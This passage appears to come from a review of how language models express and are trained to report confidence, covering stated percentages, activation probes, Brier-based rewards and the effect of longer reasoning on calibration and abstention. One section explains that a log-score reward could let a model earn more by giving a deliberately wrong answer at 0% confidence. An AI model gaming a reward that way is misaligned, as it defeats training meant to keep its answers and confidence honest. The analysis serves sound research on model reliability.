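The easiest signal to obtain is a number in the reply. When prompted, the model gives an answer and the probability that it is right, and software reads the number from the text. This takes a few extra tokens and works with any model, including those whose token probabilities are unavailable. Some prompts use verbal ratings instead. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a ten-step scale from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

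Models generate their stated confidence as text, and they tend to use a few round, high numbers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91% of the values from non-reasoning models were multiples of five, compared with 61% for reasoning models. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled responses to mathematics questions from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below one half, and the values clustered near the top of the scale even when the answer was wrong.

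If a model's stated confidences bunch at 90%, 95% and 100%, the risk-coverage curve has only three points, and an operator can't choose a trade-off between them. With a penalty of c = 20, the best threshold is just above 95%, so the operator would have to release only the answers marked 100%.

How well newer models do depends on the model and the task. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 commercial models 200 unpublished four-option questions, including some about things the models could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.19, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.10, about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question, while five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. The Brier score also rewards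 accuracy, so these figures don't measure the quality of the models' confidence alone.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that, in a test of question answering by AI agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated under normal conditions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

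Stated confidence can be far too high and still rank questions usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave each one a probability of success and then tried to solve it. After the researchers removed conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The average stated probability was 62%, but the model settled only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every conjecture a 50% chance.

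Yet the AUROC was 0.71. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with those 17, but should not read the ratings as literal probabilities.

The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes. Choosing problems for their high estimates also exaggerates the overconfidence, because it favours problems whose estimates are too high. Even a forecaster with unbiased errors would have appeared overconfident on these problems. That effect alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 62% and 10%.

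### Probes on internal activations

For every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that estimates from these numbers whether an answer is correct. To build one, a researcher runs the model on questions with known answers, saves the activations h from a chosen layer and token, and labels each of the model's answers right or wrong. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

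Running a probe takes almost no compute, but building one requires labelled questions and access to the model's internals. For most commercial models, only the company that runs the model has that access, so no one else can build a probe for it.

As with token probabilities, a probe's performance depends on which tokens it uses. Orgad and colleagues found that information about correctness was strongest at the tokens of the answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model on trivia, a probe on the last token of the response had an AUROC of 0.71, and a probe on the answer tokens had 0.85. The best token-probability score in their main comparison had an AUROC of 0.75, and P(True) had 0.74. On mathematics, the probe had 0.92 and the token probabilities had 0.71.

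Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, average the activations over all the response tokens and train a classifier, or probe, on the result. They tested six models on multiple-choice questions, software tool calls and summaries of scientific papers. They scored each confidence signal on how well it released right answers and withheld wrong ones, averaged over all thresholds, as a fraction of a perfect signal's score. The raw probability of the answer scored 0.72 on multiple-choice questions, 0.53 on tool calls and 0.66 on summaries, while probes on late layers scored 0.83, 0.87 and 0.77.

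Some of that gain comes from better calibration rather than from the activations. Rescaling the raw probability to match observed accuracy, without using the activations, scored 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77. The probe therefore added nothing to the rescaling on summaries. It added something on tool calls, but most of the improvement there came from the rescaling.

A probe may also pick up how hard a question looks rather than whether this particular answer is right. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tests a probe on the activations at the end of a programming task, before the model has written any code. The probe predicted whether the code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 from the length of the task alone. Length is a crude measure of difficulty, though, so the probe may still be picking up difficulty that length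 misses.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a tougher comparison that includes the question's category, which already explains most of the variation in correctness. Adding activations improved the accuracy of the prediction by about two percentage points across all questions, but made it slightly worse for questions about obscure subjects. The paper gives a reason to expect this, calling correctness "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent". In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations raised AUROC by between 0.002 and 0.06 over that from two models' outputs alone. The gains were smallest on a task where the outputs left little room for improvement.

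An estimate of difficulty still helps decide which questions to decline. However, a probe that uses only the question gives the same value whatever the model writes afterward, so it can't detect whether longer reasoning has corrected the answer.

Probes also transfer badly between tasks that need different skills. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one task worked on others that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts, but otherwise did no better than token probabilities. An operator who moves a probe from trivia to medical questions therefore needs new labelled examples.

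### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of reading confidence from a finished model, developers can train the model to state it accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the training subtracts the Brier score from the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. The result is

R = z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

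Suppose the answer has probability p of being right. Subtracting its expected Brier score from p gives an expected reward of

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so stating the true probability is best. The reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The second property can fail under other rewards. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, another standard way to score forecasts, can also favor deliberate errors. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would then have an expected reward of −0.31, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. The deliberately wrong answer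 would have the higher expected reward whenever the best available answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining two documents, and removed one or both documents from some questions to make the answers uncertain. With the ordinary reward, accuracy was 63.0%, calibration error was 0.37 and AUROC was 0.50, so the stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers no better than chance. With the new reward, accuracy was almost unchanged at 62.1%, calibration error fell to 0.03 and AUROC rose to 0.69. On six other datasets, the new reward cut calibration error from 0.46 to 0.21 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.68.

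In a separate run on mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and AUROC rose from 0.47 to 0.67. A second full-sized model, trained only to judge the first model's answers, reached an AUROC of 0.78 on the same problems. Using this second model takes about twice as much compute, and its AUROC dropped to 0.55 on unfamiliar datasets, where the model trained with the new reward scored 0.60.

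Most of the improvement came from the new reward rather than from the new prompt, which also told the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave the same prompt to the model with the ordinary reward, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model with the new reward reached 0.09 without writing any analysis. Even with the new reward, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100% on unfamiliar datasets.

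Wang, Luo and colleagues found a limit to this kind of training. Reinforcement learning adjusts only what the model samples, and a model that nearly always writes 95% rarely samples 30%. They show that the push towards any confidence value equals the probability of writing it times how far its reward exceeds the average. For example, if the true chance of being right is 30% and the model writes "30%" once in 100 responses and "95%" in the rest, the push towards "30%" is about 25 times weaker than if the model wrote each half the time.

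Training an 8-billion-parameter model with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards* reduced its calibration error, but AUROC did not rise during training. The model's confidence mostly shifted between a few frequently used values. On held-out mathematics tests, however, AUROC was 0.82, up from 0.72 before training. But between an easier and a harder mathematics test, accuracy fell by 39% and average confidence by only 10%.

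They remedy this with a round of imitation training before the reinforcement learning. The untrained model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and its own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The training set contains equally many responses for each target value, so the model learns to use the whole scale. The model learns only the confidence from wrong responses, not the reasoning.

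With this preparation, the same reward lowered the calibration error on mathematics from 0.14 to 0.09 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On general questions, which were unlike those in training, the calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.18, but AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71.

The preparation alone, without reinforcement learning, cut the original model's calibration error on those general questions from 0.47 to 0.25, but it also lowered the model's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

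### Errors a model makes consistently

A model can also learn to predict, before it answers, whether it will get a question right. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained a model to predict the share that would be right. Its AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions, 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage, and 0.62 on school mathematics. Adding three other kinds of task to the training raised the mathematics figure to 0.75, although the training still included none of the school mathematics problems. The model had learned something general about its own abilities, but not enough for its predictions to be relied on in an unfamiliar field.

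Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what models learn from such training. They trained ten small open models on science, medicine and arithmetic questions with fixed options, which the models answered without reasoning. For each question they measured accuracy as the probability the model gave to the correct option. They also measured how concentrated its probabilities were, using

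1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy, a measure of spread. The result is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability.

Accuracy and concentration usually rise together, because the option a competent model favours is normally right. But when the model gives most of its probability to a wrong option, concentration is high and accuracy is low. For example, if the wrong option gets 0.97 and the other three get 0.01 each, accuracy is 0.01 and concentration is 0.88.

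Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training set. The two figures are not entirely comparable, because the untrained models wrote their confidence as a number while the trained models used a probe.

The trained confidence tracked accuracy more closely than concentration when the new questions were similar to the training questions, and tracked concentration more closely when they were less similar. The arithmetic categories were close to one another, and after arithmetic training, the confidence of one model with 9 billion parameters on new arithmetic questions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with concentration. The medical test covered separate specialties, such as ophthalmology. After training on medical questions, the same model's confidence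 on new medical topics correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with concentration. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, confidence also followed concentration.

On many medical questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option, its accuracy was near zero but its trained confidence was high. Training had taught the model to detect when its answers varied, and they did not vary on these questions. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the level of chance, even though its accuracy often did.

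A confidence threshold can therefore catch low-confidence errors but miss high-confidence ones. Raising the threshold may even increase the proportion of high-confidence errors among the remaining mistakes, because it removes the low-confidence ones first. Asking the model again is unlikely to help with high-confidence errors, since most samples will repeat them.

Yax and colleagues argue that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, with no internal signal to distinguish them. But Orgad and colleagues found cases in which a probe could identify the correct answer from a model's activations even though the model kept writing a wrong one. However, their probes were trained on labelled answers to similar questions, and Yax and colleagues also found that confidence followed accuracy in that setting. Labelled examples can show that a model is usually wrong about a particular drug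 or kind of date, but without them, a mistake the model always makes looks much like something it knows.

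## Longer reasoning and the accuracy of confidence scores

A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more material for judging its answer. This may make its confidence more accurate, or its confidence may simply rise as the reasoning settles on an answer, right or wrong. Jurayj and colleagues looked for an improvement in the accuracy of confidence on competition mathematics problems, where longer reasoning clearly helps models find the answer.

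Jurayj and colleagues tested two models with 32 billion parameters each, s1-32B and R1-32B. DeepSeek trained R1-32B on reasoning generated by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The models answered the 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students. The researchers used budget forcing to set 76 reasoning budgets, from 500 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 100, and examined each model's answer and that answer's probability at every budget. AIME answers are whole numbers written with three digits, so no answer gets a lower probability just because it is longer.

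### Thirty mathematics problems

At a confidence threshold of 0, the system released every answer, and accuracy rose with the budget for both models. At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95, it withheld answers at small budgets and released more correct ones at larger budgets. R1-32B's average confidence in its correct answers also rose with the budget, even as it answered more questions correctly. Low confidence in the new correct answers could have lowered this average.

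When both models always answered, as Exam Odds encourage, they improved at a similar rate. Under Jeopardy Odds, a threshold of 0.95 gave both models much better scores than always answering, and R1-32B was well ahead of s1-32B at large budgets. Under High-Stakes Odds, the models also differed at high thresholds, which an ordinary accuracy test would have missed. Jurayj and colleagues chose 0.95 as an illustration and don't claim it is the best.

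They conclude that more compute can help models distinguish their correct answers from their incorrect ones. This requires confidence to rise more for correct answers than for wrong ones. They plot the confidence of the wrong answers but report neither its average nor an AUROC. They do note that s1-32B separates its right and wrong answers less well than R1-32B.

At high thresholds, the system sometimes answered more questions with a larger budget, but less accurately, as if it had gone from 9 right out of 10 to 12 right out of 15. That can happen only if more wrong answers pass the threshold, so some wrong answers must have gained confidence too.

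Part of the rise in confidence probably comes from interrupting the model less. A model that must answer mid-calculation spreads its probability over many numbers. Once it finishes, it puts most of the probability on the number it derived, whether or not the derivation is sound. A low probability is therefore a good sign that a solution is unfinished, which is useful to an operator, but the probability is weak evidence of whether a finished solution is correct.

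Thirty problems are also too few to measure discrimination precisely. The paper gives no error bars, but if a model gets 15 right and 15 wrong and has an AUROC of 0.80, the 95% margin of error is about 0.16 either way. Testing 76 budgets adds little information, because they all use the same problems and, with randomness off, largely the same reasoning cut at different points. Under High-Stakes Odds, the score can depend on a single problem.

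### Reasoning models and stated confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used far more questions and measured stated confidence instead of token probabilities. It compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model worked out an answer, assessed its confidence, and chose one of ten bands, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The study used 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA test factual recall. The other four sets contain multiple-choice questions from the harder benchmarks SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, and half of these questions are mathematical.

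Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model did better on all three of calibration error, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, for example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had a calibration error of 0.129, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model with the same base, had an error of 0.042. Their accuracy was almost the same (72% and 73%), so better answers can't explain the gap. The non-reasoning model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bands, while the reasoning model used more of the scale.

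On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart GLM-4 (57% against 64%), but it had a lower calibration error and a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64).

The three exceptions that Yoon and colleagues discuss all concern AUROC on multiple-choice questions. The non-reasoning model GLM-4 had a higher AUROC than its reasoning counterpart, GLM-Z1, on both mathematics sets, and the non-reasoning EXAONE-3.5 had a higher AUROC than its counterpart on the non-mathematical SuperGPQA questions. The non-reasoning models tended to state 95% confidence when their result appeared among the options. When it didn't, they picked the nearest option and stated 85%. Yoon and colleagues call this an unearned advantage, but the lower confidence is justified because a result that matches none of the options is a sign of a mistake. Open questions wouldn't provide this signal.

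The count of 33 is probably a little too high. The full results show a fourth exception, in which R1-Distill-Qwen had a worse calibration error than Qwen2.5 on MMLU-Pro mathematics (0.105 against 0.094). The tables also give identical figures for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, on all six sets. One model's figures were probably copied by mistake, which would make six of the 36 comparisons unreliable.

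A separate run that included Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison, because the same model can answer with its reasoning mode on or off. The models in this run rated their confidence in words, without percentages. Turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3's calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78. Accuracy rose by less than three points.

How much reasoning seems to help depends on how the model expresses its confidence. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain probability instead of one of ten bands, R1-Distill-Qwen's calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.184, hardly better than Qwen2.5's 0.195. But its AUROC was clearly higher, at 0.81 against 0.74. With the ten bands, R1-Distill-Qwen was much better calibrated than Qwen2.5, but its AUROC was 0.78 against 0.77, a difference well within chance.

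### Confidence in the course of reasoning

Yoon and colleagues tested whether the reasoning itself was responsible by cutting each response at eleven points, from start to end, and making the model give an answer and a confidence at each. They used the factual questions, where stopping early changes accuracy only a little. For the reasoning models, calibration and AUROC improved steadily with later cuts in nearly every case. The non-reasoning models mostly showed no trend, and a few got worse.

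When asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500, R1-Distill-Qwen would have correctly answered Cleisthenes wherever the researchers stopped its reasoning, but its confidence changed along the way. It rose when the model recalled a supporting detail, fell when Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again after the model ruled him out. When an alternative is harder to rule out, the same process should leave the model less confident.

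Yoon and colleagues then removed parts of the reasoning and asked the same model for an answer and a confidence score based on what was left. GPT-4.1 did most of the editing. One version left out phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", and another kept only the steps that supported the final answer.

| Reasoning kept | TriviaQA calibration error | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA calibration error | NonambigQA AUROC |
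|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| All but the assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| All but the hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| All but the alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Without the alternatives and backtracking, calibration was about as bad as with no reasoning. AUROC fell much less, so even a one-sided argument helped the model rank its answers. Removing the hedging phrases made calibration worse but improved AUROC. On TriviaQA, the model then gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were usually right. An operator who has labelled questions to rescale the confidence values would do better with that version than with the original.

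These edits show that a model becomes overconfident when it is given only the arguments for its answer, but not that considering even more alternatives would help. Yoon and colleagues tested that more directly by adding "Wait" when the model had finished, and the longer reasoning did not reliably improve calibration. They attribute the gains from reasoning to its quality rather than its length. Consistent with this, putting three examples of such reasoning in the prompt cut the calibration error of the non-reasoning GLM-4 on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.029 and raised its AUROC from 0.63 to 0.80.

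*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports the opposite trend for confidence based on token probabilities, with calibration error rising from 0.186 at the start of the reasoning to 0.312 at a later step. Average confidence hardly changed between steps, but accuracy changed more. Confidence at every step is compared with the correctness of the final answer, so accuracy should vary only if the steps include different sets of questions. Short responses have no late steps, so the late figures may simply come from harder questions.

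Results for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, look more like the pattern Yoon and colleagues found. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through their tasks were 77% confident on average but succeeded 31% of the time. By the end, their average confidence had fallen to 65%, and their calibration error had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34. Until close to the end, confidence was a poor guide to which tasks would fail. But agents see the results of their actions as they work, so their later confidence rests on new information as well as more thinking.

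### Hard factual questions

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, also compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and found that reasoning training helped on mathematics but not on hard factual questions. They asked each model for its confidence, from 0% to 100%. On 60 AIME problems, each run five times, accuracy rose from 10% for the non-reasoning model to 66% for the reasoning model, calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.24, and AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.81.

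If both models were overconfident throughout the scale, these figures imply an average confidence of about 85% for the non-reasoning model and 90% for the reasoning model. In that case, calibration improved because accuracy rose more than confidence did. The higher AUROC is better evidence than the improved calibration that the confidence values became more informative.

On SimpleQA, the short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used, the calibration error rose from 0.62 to 0.70 and AUROC stayed at about 0.61. The same reasoning model had looked very well calibrated on TriviaQA. It answered 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but only 7% of the SimpleQA questions, so its usual stated confidence of around 80% was much closer to its accuracy on TriviaQA. The two studies also used different methods to obtain confidence scores, so question difficulty may not fully explain the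 difference in calibration.

The models also attempted different questions. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, a test of up-to-date facts, Qwen2.5 left 2,492 questions unanswered and R1-Distill-Qwen only 76. Zeng and colleagues calculate calibration from attempted questions alone, so R1-Distill-Qwen's score includes many questions that Qwen2.5 left unanswered. R1-Distill-Qwen got 3.7% of those questions right. But its calibration error was also higher on questions that both models attempted, at 0.64 against 0.59 for Qwen2.5, so the difference in attempted questions explains only part of the result.

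DeepSeek's full-sized models did not follow this pattern. On the factual questions that both attempted, DeepSeek-R1 had a calibration error of 0.32, compared with 0.50 for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. Reinforcement learning may be one reason. Skywork-OR1-32B, a version of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B trained further with reinforcement learning, had a calibration error of 0.62 on SimpleQA, about the same as Qwen2.5. Model size may be another reason, since DeepSeek-R1 also answered more of the questions correctly.

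Most of these comparisons are between models with different training, so they don't show what happens when one model reasons for longer. Zeng and colleagues examined response length on science questions and found that longer responses were less accurate and that the models stated lower confidence in them. Calibration error stayed roughly flat up to 10,000 tokens, then rose modestly for the smaller models. Question difficulty may explain both the length and the errors, and the models' confidence partly reflected that difficulty.

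*Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) finds a similar difference within individual responses from two 8-billion-parameter models. Confidence tended to reach a high level early and stay there when the final answer was correct. When the answer was wrong, the reasoning went on longer and confidence kept fluctuating. An operator could therefore learn from how confidence changes during reasoning as well as from its final value.

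On tasks with several correct solutions, a model has to judge whether it has found them all. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports that models were less confident on such tasks when their reasoning chains were longer. As the tasks became harder, models using long reasoning lowered their confidence, while models using short reasoning stayed confident even though they missed many more solutions. A longer search can find solutions that the first attempt missed, which is a good reason for the model to doubt that its list is complete.

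### Building on an early guess

Reasoning can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer. A language model generates each token based on everything it has already written, so an early guess influences the later steps that are supposed to test it. *Concise-9B* (2026) measured when a reasoning model settles on an answer by checking every 2,048 tokens what it would answer. In responses that ended with a wrong answer, about 59% of the reasoning came after the model had settled on that answer, compared with about two thirds when the answer was right. Much of a long response therefore leaves the answer unchanged, though it may change the model's confidence.

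Token probabilities are especially likely to rise with longer reasoning even when accuracy does not, because a longer chain gives the model more of its own conclusion to copy. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. In one experiment, a model answered, reasoned further and answered again several times, with all its earlier answers still in view. After a single round, the probability of the answer was close to 1, although the model was not becoming more accurate. In ordinary responses to one set of questions, wrong answers also tended to have higher probabilities when the reasoning mentioned them more often.

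*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) compares models that answered immediately with models that reasoned first. Reasoning raised confidence in both right and wrong answers, but more in the wrong ones. Some of that difference may be a ceiling effect, because confidence that starts at 95% can rise by at most five points. But the share of wrong answers with high confidence also grew, and calibration got worse for most of the models. An operator using a fixed confidence threshold would have released more wrong answers.

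*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examines confidence in wrong answers using only questions that models got wrong at every reasoning setting. Accuracy on those questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the average confidence. From low to high reasoning, average confidence rose by seven percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by two for a Claude model. This is direct evidence that models can become more confident in persistent mistakes when they reason longer. The analysis excludes every question that models answered correctly after longer reasoning.

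The same thing can happen with missing facts. Zhao and colleagues saw a model go from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of that wrong date. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) calls this process hypothesis lock-in, but its test used just 47 trap questions, and the one model tested at several budgets had its lowest calibration error (0.015) at the largest budget. The paper also reports that this model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.245 at that budget. The two figures can't both be right, because calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

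Checking alternatives and entrenching a first guess can both produce long responses with many "Wait"s. They differ in whether the check could have changed the answer. Recalculating a sum by another method might expose an error, but repeating a half-remembered date adds no evidence for it. This may partly explain why the gains are clearer on mathematics than on hard factual questions.

### Overthinking

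Very long reasoning can also reduce accuracy. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises with reasoning length and then falls. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, produced this pattern by repeatedly adding "Wait" to the reasoning of three small models with up to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smallest model scored 82.2% with its usual 385 tokens, 87.3% with about 1,100 and 70.3% with nearly 16,000.

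Ghosal and colleagues sampled several final answers from that model after each "Wait" and found that their entropy rose from 0.23 at the usual length to 2.79 at about 6,100 tokens. If they used natural logarithms, this is equivalent to going from just over one equally likely answer to about 16. A confidence score based on the answer's probability would have fallen, whereas in *The Cost of Reasoning* it rose almost to 1. When small models are pushed far past their normal stopping point, their reasoning may stray from the problem instead of becoming repetitive.

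Ghosal and colleagues think that even the early gain in accuracy comes from this growing spread, and they illustrate the idea with a simple model. Suppose answers follow a bell curve, and the reward for an answer is another bell curve centred on the best one. If d is the distance between the two centres and s is the sum of the two variances, the average reward is

(1/√(2πs)) · exp(−d²/(2s)).

The average reward is largest when s = d². If the model's typical answer is off target, some extra randomness therefore raises the average reward, because more answers land near the best one by luck, but too much lowers it again. If the typical answer is on target, d is zero and any extra randomness lowers the average reward.

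The model shows that accuracy could rise without better reasoning, but not that this happens in practice. In school mathematics, an answer of 41 earns nothing when the correct answer is 42, so rewards don't follow a smooth curve. The measurements show only that entropy and accuracy change together. Ghosal and colleagues average the entropy over all questions, so the results don't show whether it rose mainly on questions the language model got wrong, which would make it a helpful warning for selective answering, or equally on all questions, which would make it useless for ranking.

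Overthinking matters most for a selective system when the model abandons a correct answer. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) report in *When More Thinking Hurts* that beyond about 7,000 tokens, R1-32B changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Their figures are not reliable enough to establish the length at which this happens. They give accuracies such as 53.8% for 60 problems answered once each, but 32 correct answers would be 53.3% and 33 would be 55%. Their running totals of right-to-wrong changes also increase where their definition requires them to decrease.

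### Guessing how confident experts are

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) varied the reasoning budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash from zero to 24,576 tokens. They took 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists label many findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers removed the labels and asked the model to guess them.

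On a numerical version of the scale, the model's average guess was 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. A second test used an international agency's categories for possible causes of cancer, and the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% without reasoning to a peak of 45.0% at a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the largest budget. With 300 statements, the early rise could easily be due to chance.

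Lacombe and colleagues call this a loss of calibration, but the model was guessing how sure scientists are of a claim. Abstention depends on how well the model can judge whether its own guess is right. For example, it could correctly guess "low confidence" and have high confidence in that guess. The experiment shows that more reasoning can push a model's ratings of scientific evidence in one direction, but not whether the model could have identified which guesses to withhold.

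Access to a search engine raised the same model's accuracy to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that the model lacked information rather than reasoning. That is plausible, but the climate reports are public, so the search may have found the original sentence with its label.

### Effort settings on newer models

Tests of newer commercial models mostly compare effort settings, and the results are mixed. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found a Brier score of 0.141 for GPT-5 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. The improvement came from moving from low to standard effort, and some of it may reflect greater accuracy rather than better confidence scores.

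*QuantSightBench* (2026) has models forecast a number by giving a range that should contain it with a stated probability. More reasoning effort generally made the ranges narrower and brought the share that contained the true number closer to the stated probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved modestly, and GPT-5.1 barely improved. *QuantSightBench* suggests that a model that is already good at forecasting may narrow its ranges without becoming any more reliable.

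In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), models stated their confidence before and after trying to solve a problem. Confidence generally fell after the attempt, and calibration improved. On TriviaQA, though, the attempt made little difference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration got slightly worse. The same model's calibration got much worse on logic problems, even though reasoning should give it something to check there.

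Models can remain very confident in their wrong answers at every level of reasoning effort. *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at different effort levels, and each model's average confidence in its wrong answers was above 91%. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, a system would probably still give many of those answers at any effort level.

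Changes in coverage can also make low effort look better than it is. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked nine reasoning models for probability estimates and found that effort had a significant effect on four of them. GPT-5.2 improved between low and medium effort. Gemini Flash, Gemini Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner scored better at low effort, but they answered fewer questions at that setting, and those tended to be easier. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no usable response to 89% of the questions because it used its entire 2,000-token allowance on reasoning. At high effort it answered all of them, so its two scores are based on very different sets of questions.

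## Longer reasoning and the model's own choice to answer

When a model decides for itself whether to say "I don't know", outside observers can't see its threshold for answering, and longer reasoning may shift that threshold without improving the answers. Zhao and colleagues looked for such shifts on factual questions and found that several models answered more questions after longer reasoning, but most of the additional answers were wrong.

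### Fourteen models without a search engine

Zhao and colleagues used questions with definite answers from three datasets. They took 800 from SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Another 600 came from FACTS Parametric, whose questions resemble search engine queries, such as "highest hockey stadium in india". They also used all 824 questions from FRAMES, which require combining facts, as in a question about which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died.

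The study lengthened the reasoning of five OpenAI models and xAI's Grok-3 mini by raising their effort setting, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by raising their token budget. For five small open models, it added "Wait" up to 12 times. At each setting, the study reports the share of all questions that the model answered correctly and the share it answered incorrectly (the wrong-answer ratio). The model abstained on the rest.

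Accuracy changed little with reasoning effort. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort but got almost the same share of questions right. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, gained three to five percentage points between low and medium effort and did not improve further at high effort.

The wrong-answer ratio changed more. On SimpleQA, it rose by about 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. With 800 questions, chance alone could produce a change of up to about five points, so all four increases are probably real.

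By contrast, Grok-3 mini's wrong-answer ratio fell by 4.4 points on SimpleQA, 8.0 on FACTS Parametric and 1.7 on FRAMES, though the FRAMES drop could easily be chance. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's ratio fell by more than 12 points on SimpleQA as its reasoning grew from 530 to 1,580 tokens, but it still gave more wrong answers than other small open models such as Qwen3-8B.

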